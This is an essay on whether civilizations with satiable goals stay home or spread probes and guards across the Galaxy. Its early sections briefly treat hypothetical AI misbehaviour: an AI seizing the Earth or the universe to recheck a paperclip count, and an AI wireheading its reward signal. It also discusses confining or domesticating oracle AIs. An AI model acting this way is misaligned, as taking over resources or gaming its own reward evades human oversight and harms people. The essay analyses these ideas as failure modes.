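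A deadline is more effective. If Sia's goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, nothing she does after that can change whether she succeeded, so she has no reason to keep checking. A deadline also limits a search. Suppose a civilization cares only about the next thousand years and its probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light. The probes can reach stars up to about 91 light years away and report back in time, so the civilization has only about 13,000 stars to search. But it must then be indifferent to a weapon that will be ready in 1,001 years, which few civilizations that want safety would accept.

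### Targets that repeat

A repeated goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, can limit how much an AI checks its work, even without a final deadline. Taking over the Earth to recheck this year's total might provoke human resistance or cause some disaster, either of which could ruin next year's production. These risks may be small, but after thousands of recounts, the chance of a miscount is smaller still. The AI therefore has a reason to stop checking this year's total and protect next year's. That reason is weaker if the AI can check safely, for example by building its computers on an asteroid that nobody wants.

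The case for a search is stronger if a civilization wants there to be no threats in any year, because a probe that reaches a star this year can also help in every later year. But a search can also create a threat. If a star has a one in 10 billion chance of having a threat, sending a probe there reduces the danger only if the probe's own chance of becoming an equally bad threat is lower than that. This risk would matter even if the civilization had no other aims and the probes were free.

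*Superintelligence 12* mentions risk aversion as another way to discourage ambitious projects. It might stop an AI from gambling on a huge expansion to protect a few paperclips. But risk aversion is also a reason to search for threats, so its overall effect on a civilization depends on whether hidden threats or faulty probes seem more dangerous.

A commenter on the same guide suggests letting the AI stop once it is between 89 and 95 percent certain. One careful count of paperclips would then be enough, but a search for threats would be only slightly shorter. Suppose a civilization expects ten threats among 100 billion stars, with every star equally likely to have one. To be 95 percent sure that none remains, it must still inspect about 99.5 percent of the stars.

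### Domesticity

Bostrom also discusses limiting where an AI acts, not just how much it produces. *Superintelligence 14*, a later guide in the same series, defines "domesticity" as giving an AI goals that limit the range of things it wants to interfere with. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, is an example. Its builders could also confine it physically, so that it would not want to escape and would not be able to.

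A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* is surprised that Bostrom thinks domesticity would be easier to achieve than giving an AI human values, since Bostrom had argued that an AI with a goal as modest as making ten paperclips might cover the universe with computers. The objection shows that limiting the scope of an AI's goal is not enough to make it domestic, because an AI that cared only about one room could still use the whole galaxy to protect it. A domestic AI must also avoid affecting the world outside.

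That requirement is hard to write safely. "Nothing outside this room should differ from how it would have been without me" is itself a none-anywhere goal, and an AI might send out probes to find and reverse its own effects. Limiting the AI's means seems safer. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests capping the total energy used by the AI and everything under its control. An AI that accepted such a cap would have to stop checking when the energy ran out, even if it was still uncertain.

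Domesticity solves the problem of incomplete coverage only by removing distant stars from the goal. A civilization that wants no threats anywhere cannot do that without giving up what it wants. But it could build domestic guards, each with a small supply of energy and no interest in anything beyond its own star. Together they would cover the Galaxy, and none would have a reason to expand. However, such a guard would ignore a neighbour that had gone wrong. For guards to check one another, each would need to care about at least the nearest few stars.

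### A clean result expires

Even a perfect inspection shows only that a star was harmless at the time. Suppose new threats arise at a rate of 10⁻¹⁷ per star per year. This figure is invented, and it is very low, since an average star would produce one threat in 100 million billion years. But in a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars, a new threat arises about once every million years. If a complete sweep takes ten million years, about ten appear before it ends:

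10⁻¹⁷ × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 10.

On average, five of these arise at stars that the probes have not yet reached, so the probes find them. The other five arise at stars that the probes have already declared safe. Even if the probes remove every threat they find, the chance that the Galaxy is free of threats when the sweep ends is only about 0.7 percent.

A civilization could begin another sweep immediately, visit each star more often, or leave a guard at every star. To compare these plans, suppose a probe takes 50 years to fly to the next star at a tenth of the speed of light, and almost no time to inspect it. Suppose also that each machine has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance per year of becoming a threat itself, which matches the earlier standard for guards of a 1 percent risk of corruption over a trillion years.

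| Plan | Machines | Time between visits | Average delay before discovery | Undiscovered threats at any time | Machines that become threats in ten million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sweeps | 500,000 | 10 million years | 5 million years | 5 | 0.05 |
| Frequent patrols | 500 million | 10,000 years | 5,000 years | 0.005 | 50 |
| Resident guards | 100 billion | None | Almost none | Almost none | 10,000 |

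Guards do best in the fourth and fifth columns, which cover only threats that arise by themselves. In 5 million years, hostile probes travelling at half the speed of light could cross the Galaxy about 25 times, so repeated sweeps would be useless against them. Patrols would give the probes an average of 5,000 years to spread, but a guard might stop the first one before it launched.

Guards also use less energy than patrols in the long run, because a guard travels to its star only once, while patrols have to make a new trip for every visit. A one-tonne probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light has more than a thousand times as much kinetic energy as a one-kilowatt guard uses in 10,000 years.

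Sweeps do best in the last column. Over ten million years, about ten threats arise by themselves, but 10,000 guards become threats. Guards would create fewer threats than arise by themselves only if each had an annual chance of corruption below 10⁻¹⁷, the same as the chance that its star produces a threat. The limit is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for patrols and 2 × 10⁻¹² for sweeps. Guards may still be the best plan if a corrupted guard usually does nothing or its neighbours can stop it.

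Guards can make a civilization safe without making it certain that the Galaxy is free of threats. If their reports are 30,000 years old on average when they arrive, the expected number of threats that have arisen since the guards sent them is 0.03. So even if every report is accurate and lists no threats, the civilization can be only about 97 percent sure that no new threat has appeared. That may be enough if the guards deal with threats before reporting them.

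### When to stop looking

People trying to eradicate weeds face a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *Optimal eradication* (2006), Regan, McCarthy and colleagues call it "fanciful" to be sure that an invasive plant is gone, because surveys miss plants and seeds survive in the soil. Officials often declare success by ad hoc judgement or an arbitrary threshold, such as 1 or 5 percent. Regan and colleagues recommend that officials stop looking when the expected costs of continuing outweigh the expected benefits.

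In its simplest form, the rule is to look again only if

q × d × L > c,

where q is the chance that a threat is present, d is the chance that one more look would find it if it is, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and c is the cost of the look.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a field contains a weed that would do $1 million of damage if nobody found it. A survey costs $5,000 and finds the weed 80 percent of the time if it is there. The first survey is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $1 million = $80,000. If it finds nothing, a second is worth about $17,400. If that also finds nothing, a third is worth only about $3,500, so the surveyors stop, even though there is still a 0.4 percent chance that the weed is there. If the damage would be $1 billion, they stop after seven empty surveys, so a loss a thousand times larger adds only five surveys.

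The surveyors have to know how often they miss plants and how long seeds survive, which can be hard to estimate. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* instead estimates the chance that a plant remains from the pattern of past sightings. If surveyors used to find the plant every year and have not seen it for ten years, it is probably gone. A civilization that has never found a threat has no past sightings on which to base such an estimate.

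The rule soon ends repeat inspections of a star, but it may exempt few stars from a first inspection. Suppose there is a one in 10 billion chance that a star contains a threat that would destroy the civilization's home system, and a probe would find and stop it 90 percent of the time. If the civilization values its home system as much as a solar mass of raw material, the inspection is worth about 1.8 × 10²⁰ kilograms of material, while the probe weighs only 1,000 kilograms. A finite loss is therefore enough to justify inspecting every star in the Galaxy, unless c also includes a substantial risk from the probes.

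Because clean results expire, the civilization must also decide when to look again. Let λ be the rate at which threats arise at a star and r the damage that an undiscovered threat does each year. If probes visit every T years and find every threat, the visits cost c/T per year, and the expected damage is λrT/2 per year. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c/λr).

With λ at 10⁻¹⁷ and annual damage equal to a billion times the resources a visit uses, the best interval between visits is about 14,000 years. If the damage is 100 times greater, the interval falls to about 1,400 years. If the interval is shorter than the time a probe needs to reach the next star, leaving a guard makes more sense than sending a patrol.

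### Unlimited losses and the demand for certainty

If L is infinite, the stopping rule is never satisfied, because any nonzero chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite cost. Finite losses can cause the same problem if their possible size has no limit. *Pascal's Muggle* traces the term "Pascal's Mugging" to 2007, when its author used it for a conflict between standard ways of assigning probabilities and of making decisions. Under the usual method of assigning probabilities, a hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to describe starts out about a million times less probable. But those 20 bits may change the loss it describes from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ deaths. The expected loss then rises by a factor of about 10⁸⁴, and a longer description could raise it further.

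The compassionate civilization is vulnerable to this problem because its value function has a maximum but no minimum. Because it is uncertain about physics, it could assign tiny probabilities to suffering far greater than the known universe could contain, and those possibilities might determine where it searches. The contented civilization is safer if its value function also has a lower limit, because L then has a maximum and the civilization can eventually stop looking.

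The rule fails when a civilization demands certainty, even if losses are limited. A civilization that insists on searching until the chance of a threat is exactly zero will never stop, because inspections can miss things. One that values certainty at 1 and any doubt at 0 has no reason to start, because no inspection can raise the value above 0. A third might value each tenfold reduction in doubt equally, so that going from 99 to 99.9 percent confidence is worth as much as going from 90 to 99 percent. This goal is insatiable. If every recheck reduces doubt tenfold and the first is worth the resources it uses, the civilization will keep rechecking forever.

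It also matters whether the civilization wants safety or certainty. As Bostrom notes, information that will never affect a decision has no value to an agent that does not want knowledge for its own sake. A civilization that wants only to be safe may have a reason to prevent experiments that could trigger vacuum decay, but none to look for decay that has already begun, since it could neither see the decay coming nor stop it.

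A civilization that wants certainty for its own sake might keep looking anyway, but there may be an easier way to produce certainty, since it is a state of the civilization's own mind. *Superintelligence 12* describes "wireheading", in which an AI that can alter its own mind produces the desired internal signal directly instead of changing the world. A civilization that wanted only to feel certain could do the same without visiting any stars.

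## Whether satiable values still predict staying at home

Civilizations that care about suffering, rules or threats can have satiable goals and still need to visit every star. Set out in full, the simple argument for staying at home runs:

1. The civilization's goal has a best possible state.
2. The civilization can reach that state, or come very close, with resources near home.
3. After that, expansion would gain it almost nothing.
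4. A civilization does not expand if it would gain almost nothing.
5. So the civilization stays at home.

Step 2 fails when values have universal scope. A civilization that wants there to be no suffering anywhere may find all the matter and energy it needs in its own asteroid belt, but it must still send some of that matter and energy to wherever the suffering is.

We can repair the argument by making step 1 more demanding. It must require that the goal concern only what happens at home, that a small share of the available resources can satisfy it, and that nothing elsewhere can spoil the result. A civilization whose goal meets all three conditions has no reason to leave.

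Even the contented civilization may not quite meet the last condition, because a catastrophe at home could destroy it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* gives a test for whether to keep backups at other stars. Let p be the chance of such a catastrophe in a billion years, V the value the civilization places on its survival, and c the value it would give up to keep the backups. Backups are worthwhile if pV > c, and c is tiny if probes take few resources. The test leaves out the risk that a backup itself becomes a threat.

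But a civilization that wants to survive somewhere has an at-least goal, which a few backups can satisfy. If it has ten sites, each with an independent 10 percent chance of destruction, the chance of losing them all is one in 10 billion. A cautious, contented civilization might therefore settle a handful of nearby stars and stop.

The repaired argument covers fewer civilizations than the original. It could still describe most of those with satiable values if universal goals are rare.

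### Partial concern and determined minorities

Most people care far more about their families and countries than about strangers, and hardly anyone spends money on the inhabitants of other galaxies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that values on a cosmic scale are very unusual today. Wealth does not seem to have changed people's priorities much. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year.

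However, a weak universal concern can become important once people have satisfied their private wants. Forethought argues that the returns on self-interested spending usually diminish faster than the returns on altruistic spending, so very rich people should shift towards altruism. Suppose a woman values x units of private consumption at the natural logarithm of x, and values each unit she spends on ending distant suffering at one millionth. An extra unit of consumption is worth about 1/x to her, so she spends her first million units on herself and gives away the rest. She would give away nothing from a fortune of 1,000 units and 99.9 percent of a fortune of a billion.

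A civilization that has met its own needs is like the richer version of this woman. It stays at home only because it is assumed to care about nobody else. Even a faint wish for others not to suffer could determine how it used its spare resources. Forethought cautions that slowly diminishing preferences need not be altruistic. Some people might want to own ever more galaxies as collector's items, or to build more shrines to themselves than a rival has. But a civilization with these wishes would also expand to other stars.

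People with weak moral concerns may also do more together than any of them would do alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of a million people values one unit spent on distant rescues as much as a hundred-thousandth of a unit spent privately. None of them would pay for a rescue alone. But if they all agree to contribute one unit, they fund a million units of rescues, which each of them values as much as ten units of private spending.

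Even without such an agreement, a minority may be enough to start expansion to other stars. Suppose a civilization has 10,000 factions, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of having both a universal goal and the means to launch probes. The chance that at least one faction has both is about 99.995 percent. Such a faction would not need great wealth, because a presence at every star takes so little material.

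The majority could stop a faction with universal goals from launching probes, and might want to if it thought the probes were dangerous. But it would have to stop every such faction for as long as the civilization lasted. If one probe escaped, the majority might have to send its own machines after it, as the enforcers of a ban on expansion would. So the rarity of universal goals keeps a civilization at home only if almost none of its members hold them or it can control those who do.

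### Whether compassion loses the race

Civilizations that care about suffering might also leave home but achieve little because others spread faster. Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, calls this the "upside-focused colonist curse". He imagines two groups competing for the same region. Both want to fill it with good things such as pleasure, but only one objects to suffering.

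Suppose expanding without precautions causes x units of suffering for every 10 units of value. A group that objects to suffering then has what Buhler calls a "disvalue penalty" of x/10, which gives it a reason to spend time and resources making expansion safer or deciding whether to expand at all. A group that doesn't object to suffering has no penalty and can leave at once. Other things being equal, the groups that care least about suffering should therefore end up with the most space.

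Buhler expects this selection to happen within civilizations as well as between them. People who joined an expansionist project to argue for caution would slow it down, so they would tend to be complacent, change their values or lose their positions. He is very uncertain how strong the effect is.

An obvious answer is to expand first and pursue other values later. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilization would lose almost nothing by doing this. He imagined "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and "Locusts", who want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can spread as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

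The Eudaimonians' probes must carry instructions for the later stage, but any such probe already needs a vast library of technical and astronomical data. Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. The expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so the gap would not keep growing until it mattered, as it would in an endless race. Error correction would also help the Eudaimonians keep their values on the way.

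Buhler thinks Shulman's reasoning works better for creating good things than for preventing bad ones. A civilization can postpone designing happy minds, but it cannot wait until the race is over to prevent wars with rivals it meets on the way, or to keep the programs running its probes from suffering. A civilization that mainly wants to prevent suffering also has more to fear from small errors, since a machine meant to create pleasure might create suffering instead. Many people also worry more about causing suffering than about failing to prevent it, which makes them reluctant to expand at all.

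The compassionate civilization avoids some of these difficulties because it does not want to create any minds. It still has to make its probes extremely reliable, which could take a long time. How much the delay matters depends on where its rivals start.

Suppose two groups travel at half the speed of light, and the careful group leaves a million years after the careless one. If they start from the same planet, the careless group stays 500,000 light years ahead and reaches every star first. If they start a billion light years apart, they meet roughly halfway, and the delay moves the meeting point by only 250,000 light years. (These figures ignore the expansion of space.) The curse could therefore be decisive between factions of one civilization but hardly matter between distant civilizations.

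Neither case gives a compassionate civilization a reason to stay at home. If it expects careless rivals to spread suffering, it has a stronger reason to leave early, or to stop them from leaving. The curse predicts that whoever controls most of space will probably care little about suffering.

A reader commenting on Buhler's essay suggests that some suffering-focused civilizations might trigger vacuum decay instead, since no rival could stop it. If physics permits this, a civilization could pursue a universal goal without leaving home, though only within the region the decay could reach.

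### Bargains with expansionists

A civilization might avoid the race by making a bargain. Although Tomasik expects space colonization to increase suffering, he advises people who share his concern not to fight it. They have little chance of stopping it, but supporters of colonization might accept safeguards in return for cooperation. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives the example of a company that trains its robots with an effective but painful algorithm. Campaigners want a ban, but the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need.

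Such a bargain can require only a small concession. Suppose campaigners have a 1 percent chance of stopping expansion, and preventing 90 percent of the suffering would require the expansionists to give up one thousandth of what they hope to gain. If the two sides fight, the expansionists get 99 percent of their goal on average and the campaigners get 1 percent of theirs. If they make a deal, the expansionists get 99.9 percent and the campaigners get 90 percent.

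Forethought calls this kind of exchange "moral trade". For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave all the other accessible galaxies to total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The contented and maximizing civilizations could make the same deal.

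Moral trade works only if the parties can rely on each other's promises, which Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make possible through unbreakable contracts. Power must also be spread widely enough for minorities to have something to offer, and the majority must not ban things that only a minority values. Timing matters too, because people who still lack ordinary comforts may give up distant galaxies in exchange for them, but people who are already very rich may want as much as they can get of whatever remains.

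Bargaining also allows threats. Someone indifferent to suffering could threaten to cause it unless others meet their demands. The compassionate civilization is especially vulnerable because it cares about suffering everywhere and its value function has no minimum. The contented civilization would not care about threats that did not affect its home. Forethought warns that if bad things weigh much more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

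Distance makes agreements hard to renew and enforce. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies about 110 million light years across. Representatives sent as radio signals from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to return. He calculates that a trillion years would allow 10,000 rounds, ignoring the expansion of space. Ord estimates that only the Local Group will still be within reach after about 150 billion years, which would allow fewer than 1,400 rounds.

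A galaxy that broke the agreement might also destroy any inspectors. Tomasik suggests giving every galaxy a balance of factions that can keep one another in check. He thinks it would be easiest to settle the terms before anyone leaves, either by allocating regions or by sending the same agreed payload everywhere. With a common payload, nobody can cheat by taking more than a fair share of space. Both plans depend on machines keeping their goals for billions of years, which he doubts they can do reliably.

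An agreement covers only the places its parties control, even if everyone keeps it. Expansionists can promise not to create suffering in their own settlements, but this does nothing for animals on planets they never visit or for the subjects of a civilization that never signed. The compassionate civilization would still have a reason to send probes to those places.

The compassionate civilization could ask the expansionists to carry rescue instructions on every probe, including probes sent to stars they did not plan to settle. If Shulman is right about how little extra data slows a probe, carrying the instructions would take almost no extra resources, although the extra journeys and the rescues would take more. The civilization could then stay at home, but machines acting on its behalf would still be at every star.

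### When both sides care about everywhere

Dividing space works for the contented and maximizing civilizations because the contented one does not care what happens outside its share. Division cannot settle a dispute between a civilization that wants to preserve wild nature everywhere and one that wants to end predation everywhere. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with animals, and each civilization controls 500. The preservationists know that the other side is remaking 500 wild worlds, and the opponents of predation know that animals are still eating one another on the other 500. Each side gets only half of what it wants, and the border protects the practices it objects to.

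Tasomik describes a better compromise for a similar dispute on Earth between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them. In his example, each side has an even chance of winning a fight and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50. They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of suffering wild animals, starting with those that matter least to the ecologists, such as many insects, while keeping examples of every species. Lifelike robots or simulations without suffering could preserve some of the spectacle. Each side might value this arrangement at 60.

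If two civilizations made the same compromise on every living planet, both would do better than if they divided the planets. This assumes that they can accept partial success. With all-or-nothing goals, neither side gains anything from a border or a compromise:

| Arrangement | Value to each side if partial success counts | Value to each side if only complete success counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting with even odds | 50 | 50 |
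| Half the planets each | 50 | 0 |
| The same compromise on every planet | 60 | 0 |

Strict opponents would therefore rather fight, at least if fighting does no damage of its own. Tomasik notes the same problem with agents whose returns increase with resources. If the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half the available matter produces only a quarter of the value, so an even chance of getting all of it is better than a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare, but a strict none-anywhere goal is a simple way to produce one. He also discusses "sacred values", which people become less willing to compromise when offered money, though they may trade one sacred value for another.

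Similar interests do not guarantee a bargain either. Forethought points out that two people who worship different deities may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Both want acts of worship, but an act that honours only one deity cannot satisfy both people.

If both civilizations agree to leave every other planet alone, the preservationists get what they want and the opponents of predation get nothing, so staying at home is not a neutral way to settle their dispute. A compromise on what happens to animals requires somebody to visit the planets and carry it out.

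### Visible and quiet expansion

The lack of any sign of aliens is evidence that civilizations stay at home only if we would be able to see the ones that did not. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) makes visibility part of its definition of a "grabby" civilization. Such a civilization expands at a steady speed, clearly changes the appearance of the space it controls, and lasts unless another grabby civilization displaces it.

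Hanson and colleagues argue that on Earth, species, cultures and organizations tend to enter unoccupied territory when it has resources that help them multiply. Using those resources usually changes how a place looks. They don't claim that these tendencies are universal, but point out that even a few civilizations following them could have a vast effect on the universe. Their reasoning applies well to a maximizer, but less well to a civilization that leaves a one-tonne guard at each star and ignores the star's energy.

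Even grabby civilizations could be hard to see. Hanson and colleagues estimate that they already control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe, and argue that we don't see any because they expand so fast. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilization that sets out from a billion light years away at a tenth of the speed of light arrives 9 billion years after the first light from its departure, so observers here have plenty of time to notice it. At 90 percent of the speed of light, they have only about 110 million years. Once it arrives, no independent civilization can develop here to look at the sky. Hanson and colleagues therefore take the fact that we see no grabby civilizations as evidence that they expand at more than half the speed of light, if they exist.

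In his quiet expansionist model, Magnus Vinding (2024) drops the assumption that expansion is visible. The aliens in this model spread as widely as grabby ones but make no obvious changes. They allow new life to evolve and intervene only to stop new civilizations from becoming rivals. Vinding claims only that the model is too plausible to dismiss.

One objection is that such aliens would have no plausible motive to stay quiet. Vinding replies that they might want to avoid attracting enemies, study young civilizations without disturbing them, or prevent their own colonies from drifting apart and fighting. They might also fear that a coalition would punish anyone who seized too much, or have motives we can't imagine. Satiable goals of universal scope provide a simpler motive. A civilization that only wants to know that there is no threat around any star has no use for most of what it finds,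 so it could be quiet without trying to hide.

Another objection is that a single defiant faction could start expanding visibly. Vinding answers that a large quiet majority could keep defectors in check, and that the first civilization in a region might impose quiet on later ones, perhaps across a billion light years. The model also allows quiet and grabby civilizations to control different regions. Defiant factions are also a problem for a civilization that stays at home, and probably a worse one, because it has no guards at the stars where defectors might go, as quiet expansionists already do.

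Buhler objected that quiet expansionists would use resources for caution and concealment, so they would spread more slowly and lose to grabby rivals. Another reader added that capturing most of a star's energy would be visible, and that using less might slow a civilization down. Vinding replied that building enormous structures could also divert resources from the frontier, and that both quiet and grabby civilizations might be able to travel at nearly the maximum possible speed. Buhler accepted that his objection would be much weaker if civilizations could reach that speed without devoting everything to it.

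Armstrong and Sandberg's plan supports Vinding on this point, because the version with fusion engines needs only six hours of power from its solar collectors. A quiet civilization could dismantle the collectors afterwards.

Hanson and colleagues also argue for grabby civilizations on the grounds that humans seem to have appeared early. If intelligent life requires six very unlikely steps, most civilizations should arise much later than ours, because many stars will far outlive the Sun. Even counting only planets that last no more than 10 billion years, Hanson and colleagues put humanity in roughly the earliest tenth of civilizations. Grabby civilizations would explain our early appearance by filling the universe and preventing later civilizations from arising.

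Quiet expansionists that let life evolve would not impose the same deadline. Vinding replies that we don't know which stars can support life, so humanity may not be early at all. Quiet expansionists might also start preventing new life later, for example after meeting a hostile rival. He adds that a quiet universe would contain more civilizations like ours than a grabby one. On some theories of probability, this makes it more likely that we live in a quiet universe. He advises caution about that argument because reasoning of this kind is notoriously hard to assess.

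### What an empty-looking sky can rule out

An empty-looking sky is strong evidence that no grabby civilization has already reached us, since we would expect to see its effects all around us. Slow grabby civilizations are also unlikely to be common, because we would have had a long time to see them coming. Surveys have found no obvious case of a galaxy where a civilization turns most of the starlight into waste heat. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* notes that this result is evidence against civilizations that use energy on the scale of a galaxy, but not against small, quiet machines.

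We can learn very little from observing the sky about whether civilizations with satiable values stay at home. Suppose we give equal probability to three hypotheses about the nearest advanced civilization: it stays at home, it has quietly placed machines around us, or it has expanded visibly. Suppose also that visible expansion would have a 90 percent chance of producing signs we would have noticed, and that the other two would produce none. Having found no signs, we should lower the probability of visible expansion from 33 percent to about 5 percent. Staying at home and quiet expansion each rise to about 48 percent, so they remain equally likely.

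It also cannot easily show that quiet civilizations are rare. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, if non-grabby civilizations last a million years, there would have to be at least ten million of them for each grabby one before we could expect even one other to be active in our Galaxy now. But they assume that non-grabby civilizations have little effect on the universe and do not stop others from becoming grabby. A lasting network of quiet guards could stop them, so the calculation does not apply to it.

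A search of the Solar System would be a better test. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* recommends looking for small artifacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, where they could survive for a long time. If careful searches found nothing, quiet expansion would become less likely. But it would be very hard to rule out a one-tonne machine buried in one of a huge number of asteroids.

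We already have better evidence about one universal goal, that there be no suffering anywhere. Animals have probably suffered on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has ended it. So it is unlikely that a civilization with this goal has long had machines here that could recognize suffering and were able and free to end it. Such a civilization's probes may still have arrived only recently, failed to recognize pain in unfamiliar creatures, or been forbidden to intervene. We can infer almost nothing from this evidence about guards that watch only for interstellar weapons, because nothing on Earth has yet given them a reason to act.
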